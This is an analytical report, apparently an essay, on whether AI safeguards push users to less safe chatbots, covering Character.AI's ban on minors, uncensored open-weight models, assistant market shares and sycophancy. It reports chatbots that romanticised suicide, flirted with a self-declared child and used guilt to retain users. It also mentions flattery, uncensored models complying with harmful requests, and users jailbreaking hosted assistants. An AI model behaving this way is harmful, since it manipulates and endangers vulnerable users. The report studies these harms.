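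For a teenager who simply continued elsewhere, the more relevant comparison is with Character.AI before the ban, and it is less favourable to the company. Dupré describes chatbots on the platform that claimed skill in suicide prevention but led users into role-plays that romanticised suicide. One tried to dissuade a reporter from calling a crisis line. In 2025 the Bureau found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had more than 3,000 chats and kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Popular apps also use emotional appeals to keep users from leaving. Julian De Freitas, who also studied the Reddit reaction to Replika's change, analysed 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of them, the reply used tactics such as guilt to keep the user talking.

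A teenager who moved from the old Character.AI to AICHIKI, where two people read flagged chats and the declared minimum age is 16, may not have become much less safe, but one who moved to an uncensored model on OpenCharacter probably did. Nearly all the small sites, however, are harder for outsiders to put pressure on. Character.AI is big enough for parents to sue and for journalists and regulators to watch, and it took down several characters after reporters flagged them. Outsiders would struggle to do the same with dozens of sites that each have one developer, and the UK's online safety law has gaps in its coverage of companion chatbots.

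The developers face the same problem that Character.AI did. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs AICHIKI from Romania, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia in her since-settled lawsuit, called the competition for Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom". But Fancsiki had already raised his site's declared minimum age before he spoke to the Bureau, so the changes haven't all been toward weaker safeguards. A site that doesn't check ages, though, risks little by raising its declared minimum.

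### Teenagers who stopped

The ban may have led some teenagers to stop using AI companions altogether. That would be a success, but it would not be visible in any rival's user figures.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) offers limited evidence of what happened. It analyses 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. One user had stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. It is unclear from the post whether they then gave up companion chatbots or found one that required less verification.

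Another minor wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health but was now closed to them because of their age. If such a user stops using chatbots, the result may be good or bad, depending on whether other help is available. Olga Lopez, aged 13, described the loss differently in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*: "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." A new site can't easily replace those memories, which may have kept some teenagers from looking for one.

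Several posters in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing creative and supportive uses. Some teenagers might have stayed under a narrower safeguard. But Character.AI had already tried filtered chat, and the stories it offered in place of open-ended chat were far less popular, according to Newser.

A repeated survey could help to estimate how many teenagers stopped using AI companions, but it would need to measure use in the past month. A survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which Deccan Herald cited when Character.AI announced the ban, found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions. Repeating the same question couldn't show that anyone had stopped, because teenagers who quit would still be counted as having used one.

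### The revolt of 2026

In May 2026, Character.AI's remaining users protested changes to the service. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry posts on the main Reddit forum, including "Anybody else quitting?" and "I'm no longer addicted, I guess." Other forums, such as CharacterAIRevolution, existed only to oppose the changes or look for alternatives.

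These users had many reasons to complain. The company had added content filters and age verification, but also many advertisements and tighter usage limits for people who didn't pay. It was promoting a video feature over ordinary chat, and it had replaced several popular models with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user found Pipsqueak 2 generic and "lobotomized", and said it tended to narrate action instead of taking part in dialogue. A thread in which staff asked for feedback on it drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

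An adult who quit that month might, within a few weeks, have seen more advertisements, hit a usage limit, lost the model behind her favourite character and been asked to prove her age. She might not know which of these made her leave. If she then joined a site with fewer filters, her move would look like displacement, even if she chose the site because it had no advertisements. Only the filters and the age checks are clearly safeguards. The new model could be partly one, if it refused more than the old models did, but the company also had a financial reason for changing models.

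That reason emerged when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from a court declaration by Colin Adams, the new chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. To save money, it had moved to cheaper computing and begun adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Advertising began in mid-2025, several months before the ban on minors.

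The ban was probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, though the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). If minors had supplied 10% of revenue, losing them would have cost the company about $0.5 million a month even at its best month's revenue, and by August 2026 it was losing $8 to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs. The audience had also shrunk well before the ban. According to DemandSage, monthly users peaked at 28 million in mid-2024.

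In late 2025, adults in the United States could face an age check while adults in Canada did not. Character.AI could therefore try to separate the effect of the checks from other influences by comparing how many adults in each country left over the next two months.

The company hoped to complete a sale by early December 2026 and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, provided the records could be transferred without new consent. A closure would send adult users looking for alternatives too, including those who had never objected to a safeguard.

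## Uncensored open-weight models and who uses them

OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from every ChatGPT user on the same day because users could reach it only through the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this. It can delete the original file and release a safer version, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working, even without an internet connection. People can also alter a copy so that it rarely refuses, and share the altered version.

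WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that the developer also can't see how people use these copies. The developer therefore can't send a conversation about self-harm to a more careful model, as OpenAI does, or estimate a user's age, as Character.AI does.

Some users like this permanence. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. One member complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their work, which can't happen with a downloaded copy. The GPT-4o protesters wanted similar stability, but OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so they would have had to settle for a different model.

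### How many uncensored models there are

The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. On one large model-sharing site, it found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. It also found 547 models that blend an uncensored model with others.

The copies make removal difficult. After the survey, an account that had published 936 copies disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs reports that further copies remain in circulation, though it doesn't give a number. But just three accounts, including the one that disappeared, produced 52% of the copies.

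An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted 11,598 models as of July 2025. That total includes copies, so the equivalent figure from 10a Labs is 12,182, not 3,471. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608.

| Survey | Period covered | Models | Share that are copies | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182 | 67% | Not reported |
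| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | 75% | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | Not reported | 43 million |

The first two totals are close partly by coincidence, because the studies used different periods, methods and definitions. 10a Labs searched for telltale keywords, added everything from 15 prolific publishers, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results without checking its decisions against human judgement. Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models already known to be uncensored and trained a program to find related ones, using details such as which model each one came from and what data its maker used. This method can identify uncensored models even if their descriptions don't say they are uncensored. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen models that the program had identified and confirmed that all of them were uncensored.

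Lin and colleagues also used a broader definition, counting any model without safety protections, including base models that never had any. 10a Labs counted only models from which someone had deliberately removed them. The broader definition adds many downloads. An unaltered base model from the French company Mistral accounts for almost 20 million of their 179 million downloads, and the ten most popular models account for nearly half. Sokhansanj's 43 million is probably a better guide to demand for altered models. For comparison, one popular ordinary model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, had 38 million downloads at the time.

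Uncensored models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied 80% of the time on average, and the unaltered ones 19%.

### Ease of use and the growth of applications

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Only 92 projects, less than 6%, were for role-play or storytelling with sexual or other explicit content.

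In a separate classification, 10a Labs judged 25% of the projects to be explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. It counted a project as explicitly malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 projects, and their human reviewers considered most of them benign and only 14 malicious. They classed 11 as malicious for explicit role-play, including a chatbot that imitated Hitler, and three for explicit storytelling. The two studies used "malicious" to mean rather different things, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much harm these projects do.

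Developers published about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, when, according to 10a Labs, a simple way of installing and running uncensored models had matured. The supply of models surged later, from about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once new software had automated most of the work.

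This suggests that developers had been waiting for easier-to-use models, not for more models. The projects' instructions support this, since 43% mention the simple installation route and only 14% mention direct downloads from the model-sharing site. One family of models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because the simple route offers it by default.

The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, which made every kind of software quicker to write. 10a Labs doesn't compare the growth with that of projects built on ordinary open-weight models. If those projects multiplied just as fast, demand for uncensored models would explain little of the growth.

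If ease of use matters this much, a provider that adds a safeguard should worry less about how many uncensored models exist than about how much effort it takes to use one. Using one took considerable effort during the period Lee and colleagues studied, which ended in January 2025. One forum member called installing a local model a "usability nightmare". Someone only mildly annoyed by a refusal would probably have given up.

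People can now use uncensored models without installing them. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connect to a messaging app, where people can talk to an uncensored model as they would to any other contact. It also describes a company that commissioned its own uncensored model and sells access to it. On the companion site OpenCharacter, users could connect uncensored models themselves. A safeguard that drove few people to uncensored models in 2024 could therefore drive more people to them today, even if the models were no better.

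### Supply and migration

None of these counts shows that anyone left an assistant. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that download totals don't show how many people use a model.

The number of models is even less informative about migration. Releases almost quadrupled after November 2025, apparently because uncensored models had become easier to make. The supply could have grown just as quickly if no users had left ChatGPT or Replika. Many makers also seem to have been experimenting, since 61% published only one model.

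Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues asked users what they had used before. WYSU gives one example of someone who may have been about to switch. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended software that removes such safeguards. The report doesn't say whether the first user took the advice.

Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 commercial websites and apps offered uncensored models, 37 of them for explicit role-play. One of these had more than 14,000 active users, less than 1% of the 2 million that Replika reported in 2023. About 71% of the 52 also offered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, or models with their safeguards intact, so some of their customers may never have used an uncensored one. Running a model at home appears rare even among people with AI partners, since only 1.3% of one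 companionship community used local models.

Many people who use uncensored models probably keep their old assistant as well. Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied still preferred companies' hosted models for demanding work, partly because those models were more capable. One member calculated that a new computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than paying OpenAI. OpenAI's user totals would not show that these people also use other models.

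### Role-play on open-weight models

The best data on what people do with open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a service that connects users and developers to hundreds of hosted models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its traffic up to November 2025, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming made up 15 to 20%.

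Open-weight models' share of role-play tokens also rose, from about 30% in May 2025 to about 58% by late 2025. Companies often restrict role-play, so this increase could be a sign of displacement from closed models.

When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. The role-play there is therefore not a sign that people moved to uncensored models. Almost all of it must have taken place on models that still had whatever safety training their developers had given them. Some of these may have been more permissive than closed models, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that this was part of their appeal. But role-play was also one of the cheaper uses of OpenRouter, so people may have changed models to save money.

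Sexual content seems to explain only part of the demand. An automated classifier put almost 60% of role-play tokens under role-playing games and about 15% under adult content. But it read no more than the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so it may have missed stories that became sexual later. It also covered only a small sample of prompts, from users who had agreed to share this data for a discount.

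Closed models may not have lost any role-play. If total role-play doubled from 100 units in May to 200 in November, the closed models' volume would have risen from 70 units to 84 even as their share fell from 70% to 42%. In that case, open-weight models would have grown mainly through new activity rather than by taking users from closed ones.

Token counts also give heavy users disproportionate weight. A chatbot typically rereads the conversation each time the user writes, and each rereading adds to the count. If each exchange is 200 tokens long, a chat of ten exchanges uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens. A chat of 100 exchanges uses about a million, or 92 times as many for ten times as much conversation. A few thousand devoted role-players could therefore outweigh a much larger number of people who ask short questions. But the counts understate private use, because OpenRouter has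 no record of what people do with models on their own computers.

### Why people choose them

Many reasons for choosing an open-weight model have nothing to do with safeguards. In the forum discussions that Lee and colleagues analysed, members valued privacy, including one who used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information confidential. Others liked experimenting without paying for every request. One member calculated that running a large batch of text locally had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest commercial service.

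Other members did object to safeguards. They called companies' filters "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some wanted to write horror stories, and others wanted erotic role-play, which they defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. The developer of one program for removing refusals told WYSU that he objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable to say. WYSU also mentions professional uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

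Lee and colleagues identified these motives by closely reading 55 discussions, but didn't count how many people had each one. The forum also attracts enthusiasts who enjoy the technical work, so its members may be quite unlike a Replika user who has just lost a romantic partner.

Model descriptions give a rough idea of what makers expect people to want. About 30% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified were advertised for explicit role-play, and 44% for uncensored content in general. Only 2% had descriptions that mentioned self-harm or mental health. A model could appear in more than one category. Makers may also misjudge demand or copy one another's descriptions.

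Providers could weaken one of these motives without giving people everything they ask for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. A novelist who wants a frightening murder scene might not look for an uncensored model if her usual assistant wrote the scene but left out usable details about the poison. Partial compliance would not satisfy someone who wanted those details.

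Some users stay with a hosted model and jailbreak it, meaning they phrase their requests to get around its safeguards. The surveys of uncensored models don't measure how common this is, and neither do companies' user totals, since people who jailbreak an assistant remain its customers. A provider could search its records for attempts, but it would miss many of the successful ones. The number of jailbreaking prompts in circulation, like the number of uncensored models, would be a poor guide to how many people use them, because anywhere from zero to thousands of people might use a given prompt.

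### Refusing less and flattering more

An uncensored model complies with more requests, but it isn't necessarily more affirming. It might explain how to forge a payslip for a loan application while telling the user that the idea is foolish. An ordinary assistant might refuse to help with the forgery but praise the same user's plan to open a restaurant.

An experiment by Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, suggests that sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests are largely separate traits. They trained three open-weight Qwen models on sycophantic replies, and used a technique that limited how much sycophancy some versions learned. For the largest model, this made one version 62% less sycophantic than a version trained in the ordinary way, but it refused direct harmful requests only about 2% more often. For the smallest model, the refusal rate fell.

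The traits were more closely connected when the user applied pressure. Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests and added a passage urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic replies had made the models much more likely to give in. Some of the less sycophantic versions regained part of the lost resistance, and the best version of the largest model regained about 95% of it. A provider that reduces sycophancy may therefore also make its assistant harder to pressure into answering harmful requests, even if it refuses plain requests about as often as before.

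The experiment changed sycophancy and measured refusals, so it can't show whether removing refusals, as makers of uncensored models do, makes a model more flattering. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that researchers could change a model's sycophantic agreement without changing its praise, and vice versa. If even these two behaviors can be changed separately, removing refusals may well leave both unchanged.

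An uncensored model could still affirm people in situations where an ordinary one would not. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher quoted by WYSU, described the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which might call building a bomb a great idea. His account is anecdotal. The original model may have been just as enthusiastic about a birthday cake but refused to discuss the bomb. Removing the refusal would then extend the model's existing flattery to dangerous plans without making it more flattering in general. The greatest danger is to someone who wants both help and encouragement with a plan to hurt themselves or others, especially if, as Hunter fears, they have nobody else to talk to.

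How much flattery a user receives may therefore depend more on the original model than on the changes made to uncensor it. In tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the ordinary versions of two open-weight models gave excessive praise about twice as often as GPT-5.4. Someone who left ChatGPT for an uncensored version of either model might well get more compliments, but she could get just as many from the ordinary version.

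## Switching between general-purpose assistants

Someone who dislikes a change to their assistant can try a large competitor for free, without installing a model. If people generally moved to whichever assistant affirmed them most, this should be visible in the usage figures for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

### Shares of the market

Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use, estimates that ChatGPT's market share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2% (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

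Later estimates vary widely because they count different things. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares website visits. IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on Sensor Tower data, compares monthly users. The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compares daily app users in the United States. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six AI* (2026) compares sessions (separate occasions of use) on websites and apps combined.

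| What the estimate counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, worldwide | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Monthly users, worldwide | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | IT之家 |
| Daily app users, United States | August 2026 | Largest, no figure given | 17.2% | 14.4% | Apptopia |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |

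A person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once counts as one daily user of each, but adds ten sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Claude's. ChatGPT can therefore dominate people's time even though many of them also use other assistants. The American figures also include Meta AI, which had a 17.7% share in August. Apptopia left Meta AI out of its earlier comparisons, so adding it accounts for part of the fall in Gemini's share from about 25% in the spring.

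A chatbot's market share can fall even if none of its users leave. According to the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the American market grew by 22% between September 2025 and March 2026, while ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from almost 52% to 38.7%. If the market had 100 daily users in September, ChatGPT had about 52 of them, and by March it had about 47 out of 122. Its share fell by a quarter, but it lost only about five users, or 9%, while its rivals gained about 27. More than five may have left, since new users could have replaced some of them, but most of the rivals' growth can't have come from ChatGPT's net loss.

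Among three assistants, US user growth was highest for the one that flattered least. In the tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave excessive praise more than twice as often as GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it least often. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's monthly app users in the United States fell by 23% in a year, while ChatGPT's rose by 87% and Claude's by 349%. Three companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and people had other reasons to choose or avoid each of them. Still, this order is the opposite of what we would expect if praise strongly attracted users.

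Grok has a reputation for fewer restrictions than its main rivals, yet its American daily users fell by 28.2% between April and June 2026, according to the July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). This is another case that doesn't fit well with the idea that permissive assistants win users. But the people who left were mostly casual users, and the proportion of heavy users among those who remained was growing. A permissive assistant could lose much of its audience and still keep the people who came for its permissiveness.

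### Two assistants, no departure

*Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reported in February 2026 that about 20% of people who used AI apps used at least two. Apptopia later applied a stricter test, counting an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. By that measure, 86% of American users used one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The difference between 20% and 14% comes from the stricter test, not from a decline in the use of multiple apps, because the February figure included people who had opened a second app just once.

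The stricter test is in some ways worse for studying displacement, because it misses some people who use two assistants. Someone who asks a second assistant about her marriage every Sunday counts as a user of one app, because she opens the second only four times in most months. Someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser at work and Gemini on her phone also counts as a user of one app.

Multi-homing can hide displacement completely. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and personal questions make up a tenth of what each of them writes. The provider makes the assistant more critical, and 100 users begin taking their personal questions to a more agreeable rival while keeping the first assistant for work. The provider still has 1,000 active users, so if it estimated the departure share from closed accounts, it would get zero. Its traffic falls by 1%, which it would probably attribute to seasonal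 variation. But a tenth of its users have moved the conversations that the safeguard was supposed to improve.

A company could instead check whether personal topics became rarer after the change. That would be a better signal but still ambiguous, because the company couldn't tell from its logs where those conversations went.

Apptopia compared the time people spent in their existing assistant in the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded either ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in their existing assistant after the download. Only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent less, with their time in ChatGPT falling by 13.5%. They averaged 24.9 minutes in ChatGPT and 26.1 in Claude. If the 24.9 minutes was measured after the download, their time in ChatGPT fell by about four minutes, so most of their time in Claude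 was additional.

However, the averages cover only days when someone opened the app. A person who gave up ChatGPT would drop out of its average instead of lowering it, and a person who used it on half as many days might not change the average at all. The time data also don't show what people talked about, and losing four minutes of conversation about whether to leave a husband would matter much more here than losing four minutes about spreadsheets.

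### From ChatGPT to Claude

In early 2026 Claude grew too fast for small changes of tone to explain. The May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of American daily app users rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. March was the decisive month, when Claude had 7.4 million downloads and its daily users rose 167%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that web visits rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April.

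Nobody has published how many of these people came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's daily users fell in March, but 9 to 10% of Americans who had never used an AI app were trying one each month, and some of them presumably began with Claude. Others kept using ChatGPT alongside Claude.

The movement started after Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards. Andrews (2026), in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*, writes that people gave political and ethical reasons for switching. She relies on people's posts and cites no survey, so the proportion who moved for those reasons is unknown. The timing of Claude's rise to the top of Apple's US free-app chart, where it reportedly overtook ChatGPT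 for the first time, supports her account.

Anthropic's refusal was a safeguard in the sense that it limited who may use a model and for what. Anthropic restricted its product and gained customers, but the restriction did not affect those customers, since none of them had been planning to build an autonomous weapon. The case therefore doesn't show how customers would respond to a safeguard that limits what a model tells them.

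Quality is the other likely reason. Similarweb's *AI Platform Personas* finds that Claude's users are 25 times as likely as the average Google searcher to visit university sites and three times as likely to visit programming sites, which suggests they want help with work or study. But these figures cover all of Claude's users, and those who arrived in March may have been less technical than earlier users.

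Tone could have mattered to some users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, and people with AI partners were discussing a move to Claude at the time. But even if all of GPT-4o's remaining daily users had moved, they would have equaled only about 11% of Claude's downloads in March, based on the highest estimate of 800,000 users worldwide. Still, if 2% of the people who downloaded Claude that month had come for affirmation, that would be almost 150,000 people, and they could not be identified from market figures.

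On the little evidence available, the people who moved probably did not get a more agreeable assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise slightly less often than GPT-5.4 did, and some Reddit users reported in 2025 that Claude criticised work that ChatGPT praised. Their new assistant still tended to favour their views, since all 54 models surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Any of them could also have told Claude on the first day to be more encouraging.

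Many of the newcomers stayed after the news coverage faded. Rijo reports that 45% of the Claude website's new users were still using it six months later, up from 25%. Claude's American daily users peaked in June and were 12.4% lower by August, but visits to its website rose by 24% in October, according to Momentic. People who had joined only to punish OpenAI would probably have gone back sooner.

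### Users who want less flattery

Some people leave because their assistant agrees with them too much. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit for words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, read a selection closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

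Many of these users tested ChatGPT before deciding what to do about it. Some proposed a deliberately bad business idea to see whether it would object, or pretended to be a different person. Others put the same question to a second assistant. So users can multi-home to check an agreeable assistant as well as to find one.

Some users stayed with their assistant and changed how they prompted it. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, such as asking ChatGPT to look for blind spots or wording questions so that they didn't hint at the preferred answer. Some users learned to skip the compliments. Others stopped using AI for anything emotional, including one who felt that loneliness had led people like him to accept flattery as companionship.

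Many users looked for a more neutral or direct assistant, often by switching to a competitor. One who had relied on ChatGPT for a start-up found that it approved every suggestion. This user set ChatGPT up to challenge faulty reasoning, and also reported moving to Grok, which had answered an offensive joke with "that's rude". The user with the restaurant plan might also switch after her first meeting with a bank. Noshin and colleagues don't estimate how many people switched, so it's unclear whether more users move towards agreeable models or away from them.

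About 10% of the forum discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% were negative. Some users in favour described trauma, isolation or a lack of support from other people. The percentages come from word matching, a crude way to detect approval, and apply only to a forum searched for complaints and praise of this kind. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the market as a whole favours either more or less flattery. A provider that reduces flattery may lose some customers and keep others who were about to leave.

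### What keeps people where they are

Relationships with AI often grow out of ordinary use, so they are hard to separate from it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Members described a relationship with ChatGPT in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, whose users have their own forums. The relationship had begun by accident during practical work in 10.2% of posts, while the person had set out to find a companion in only 6.5%.

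Few of these people seem to have switched platforms. About 2.9% of the posts described doing so, and 1.3% involved a model on the user's own computer. The sample may undercount switching, however. It runs from December 2024 to August 2025, so it ends in the month when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. It also contains only the posts that Reddit ranked highest, and farewell posts may not get many votes.

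One reason users stay with an assistant is that it remembers their conversations. A member of the community was distressed when a fault erased most of a long conversation and the companion remembered none of it. Switching to a rival used to mean losing this memory too, but Andrews notes that people can now transfer their chat history and saved context to Claude. Members also asked the companion to describe its style in detail, saved the description and pasted it back in whenever an update changed the companion's voice. They developed this method to stay with ChatGPT, but the same description would also work with a competitor's model.

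Habit probably does more than memory to keep most people using an assistant. Apptopia found that about 68% of the heaviest AI users were still in that group a month later and almost none gave up AI apps entirely, whereas half of the lightest users dropped out each month. About a quarter of those who dropped out returned the next month, so a count taken four weeks after a safeguard was introduced would include many temporary departures. In early 2026, churn (the share of users who stop using an app) was 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for both Claude and Grok, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. For Meta AI it was 53% in August.

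Price deters the heaviest users from switching assistants. A second free account costs nothing, but Andrews points out that Claude's free plan limits messages over a rolling five-hour window and that ChatGPT's is more generous. Such limits hardly matter to someone with one question about a lease, but someone who uses an assistant as a companion every evening would soon have to pay, possibly for two subscriptions at once.

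Better models get people to try an assistant more easily than they get them to stay. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, American downloads rose by 16.6% but daily users by only 1.9%. Apptopia thinks most people settle on one app because the leading models are so similar and companies quickly copy one another's improvements. But that similarity also means that someone annoyed by something else, such as a colder tone, loses little by switching.

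Which assistant a user switches to may depend on what is already on her phone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes much of Gemini's rise to Google's promotion of it on Android, including notifications that lead from a search into a chat. People who reach Gemini this way haven't compared its warmth with ChatGPT's. If a safeguard causes a mildly dissatisfied user to leave ChatGPT, she may well switch to whichever assistant is easiest to reach, which could be just as careful.

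## When departures cancel the benefit of one provider's safeguard

A natural objection to any safeguard that one provider adopts alone is that users who are refused will go somewhere worse. The developer of the companion site AICHIKI similarly said that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

The objection holds only if users leave because of the safeguard, they end up with a less safe service, and the extra harm they suffer there outweighs the harm prevented among the users who stay. A safeguard can send some people to a more dangerous service and still do more good than harm if many more people stay and benefit.

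### What the objection assumes

Some users leave because of safeguards, including the former ChatGPT users who blamed routing, but no outsider knows what share of Replika, ChatGPT or Character.AI users left for this reason.

For a safeguard to increase harm, some users must move to a service that is less safe than the provider's own product was before the change. Suppose the user with the restaurant plan moves to a rival that praises her every evening, just as her old assistant did before the provider changed it. She loses the safeguard's protection, but she is no worse off than if the provider had done nothing. A company that says its competitors would offer what it used to offer has reason to worry about revenue, but it hasn't shown that its safeguard would do harm.

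The evidence is mixed on whether users who leave end up with a worse product. Users who left ChatGPT for Claude probably didn't get a more flattering assistant, but a teenager who left Character.AI for an uncensored model on OpenCharacter probably moved to a more dangerous one.

Nobody has measured how much harm users suffer before a safeguard, after it, and at an alternative provider. This would be hard to measure because a single scale would have to cover a bad investment, a broken friendship and a suicide attempt. But arithmetic can show how bad the alternative would have to be, and how many users would have to switch to it, for departures to cancel the safeguard's benefit.

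### The break-even departure share

Let h₀ be the average harm per user before the safeguard, h₁ the average harm to those who stay after it, and h₂ the average harm to those who move to a less restricted alternative. The value of h₁ should include any distress that the change itself causes, which was considerable for some Replika users. If *d* is the departure share and everyone else stays, the average harm after the change is

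(1 − *d*)h₁ + *d*h₂.

The safeguard fails when this is more than h₀, which happens when

*d* > (h₀ − h₁)/(h₂ − h₁).

Suppose h₀ = 1, h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 3. The safeguard removes 60% of the harm for people who stay, and the alternative is three times as harmful as the original product. The threshold is 0.6/2.6, or about 23%. If 10% of users move, the average harm is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66, so the safeguard still cuts harm by 34%.

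Each person who moves suffers two extra units of harm, and each person who stays is spared 0.6 units. The benefit to a little over three people who stay therefore offsets the harm to one who moves.

The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Harm before (h₀) | Harm to those who stay (h₁) | Harm at the alternative (h₂) | Departure share at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
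| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 5% |

In the top row, the alternative is only as bad as the old product, so the safeguard can't increase harm even if everyone leaves. In the bottom row, the safeguard prevents so little harm among those who stay that its benefit is canceled if just 5% of users leave. Refusing to joke about cheating in a video game is probably a safeguard of this kind, since it annoys the user and protects almost nobody.

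For a product as large as ChatGPT, these averages make the objection look weak. If a safeguard like the one in the main example drove away 0.1% of users, the alternative they switched to would have to be about 600 times as harmful as the original product to cancel the benefit. That 0.1% is the share of users who still chose GPT-4o before its retirement. But the calculation assumes that the people who leave are no more vulnerable than other users.

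### When the harm falls on a few users

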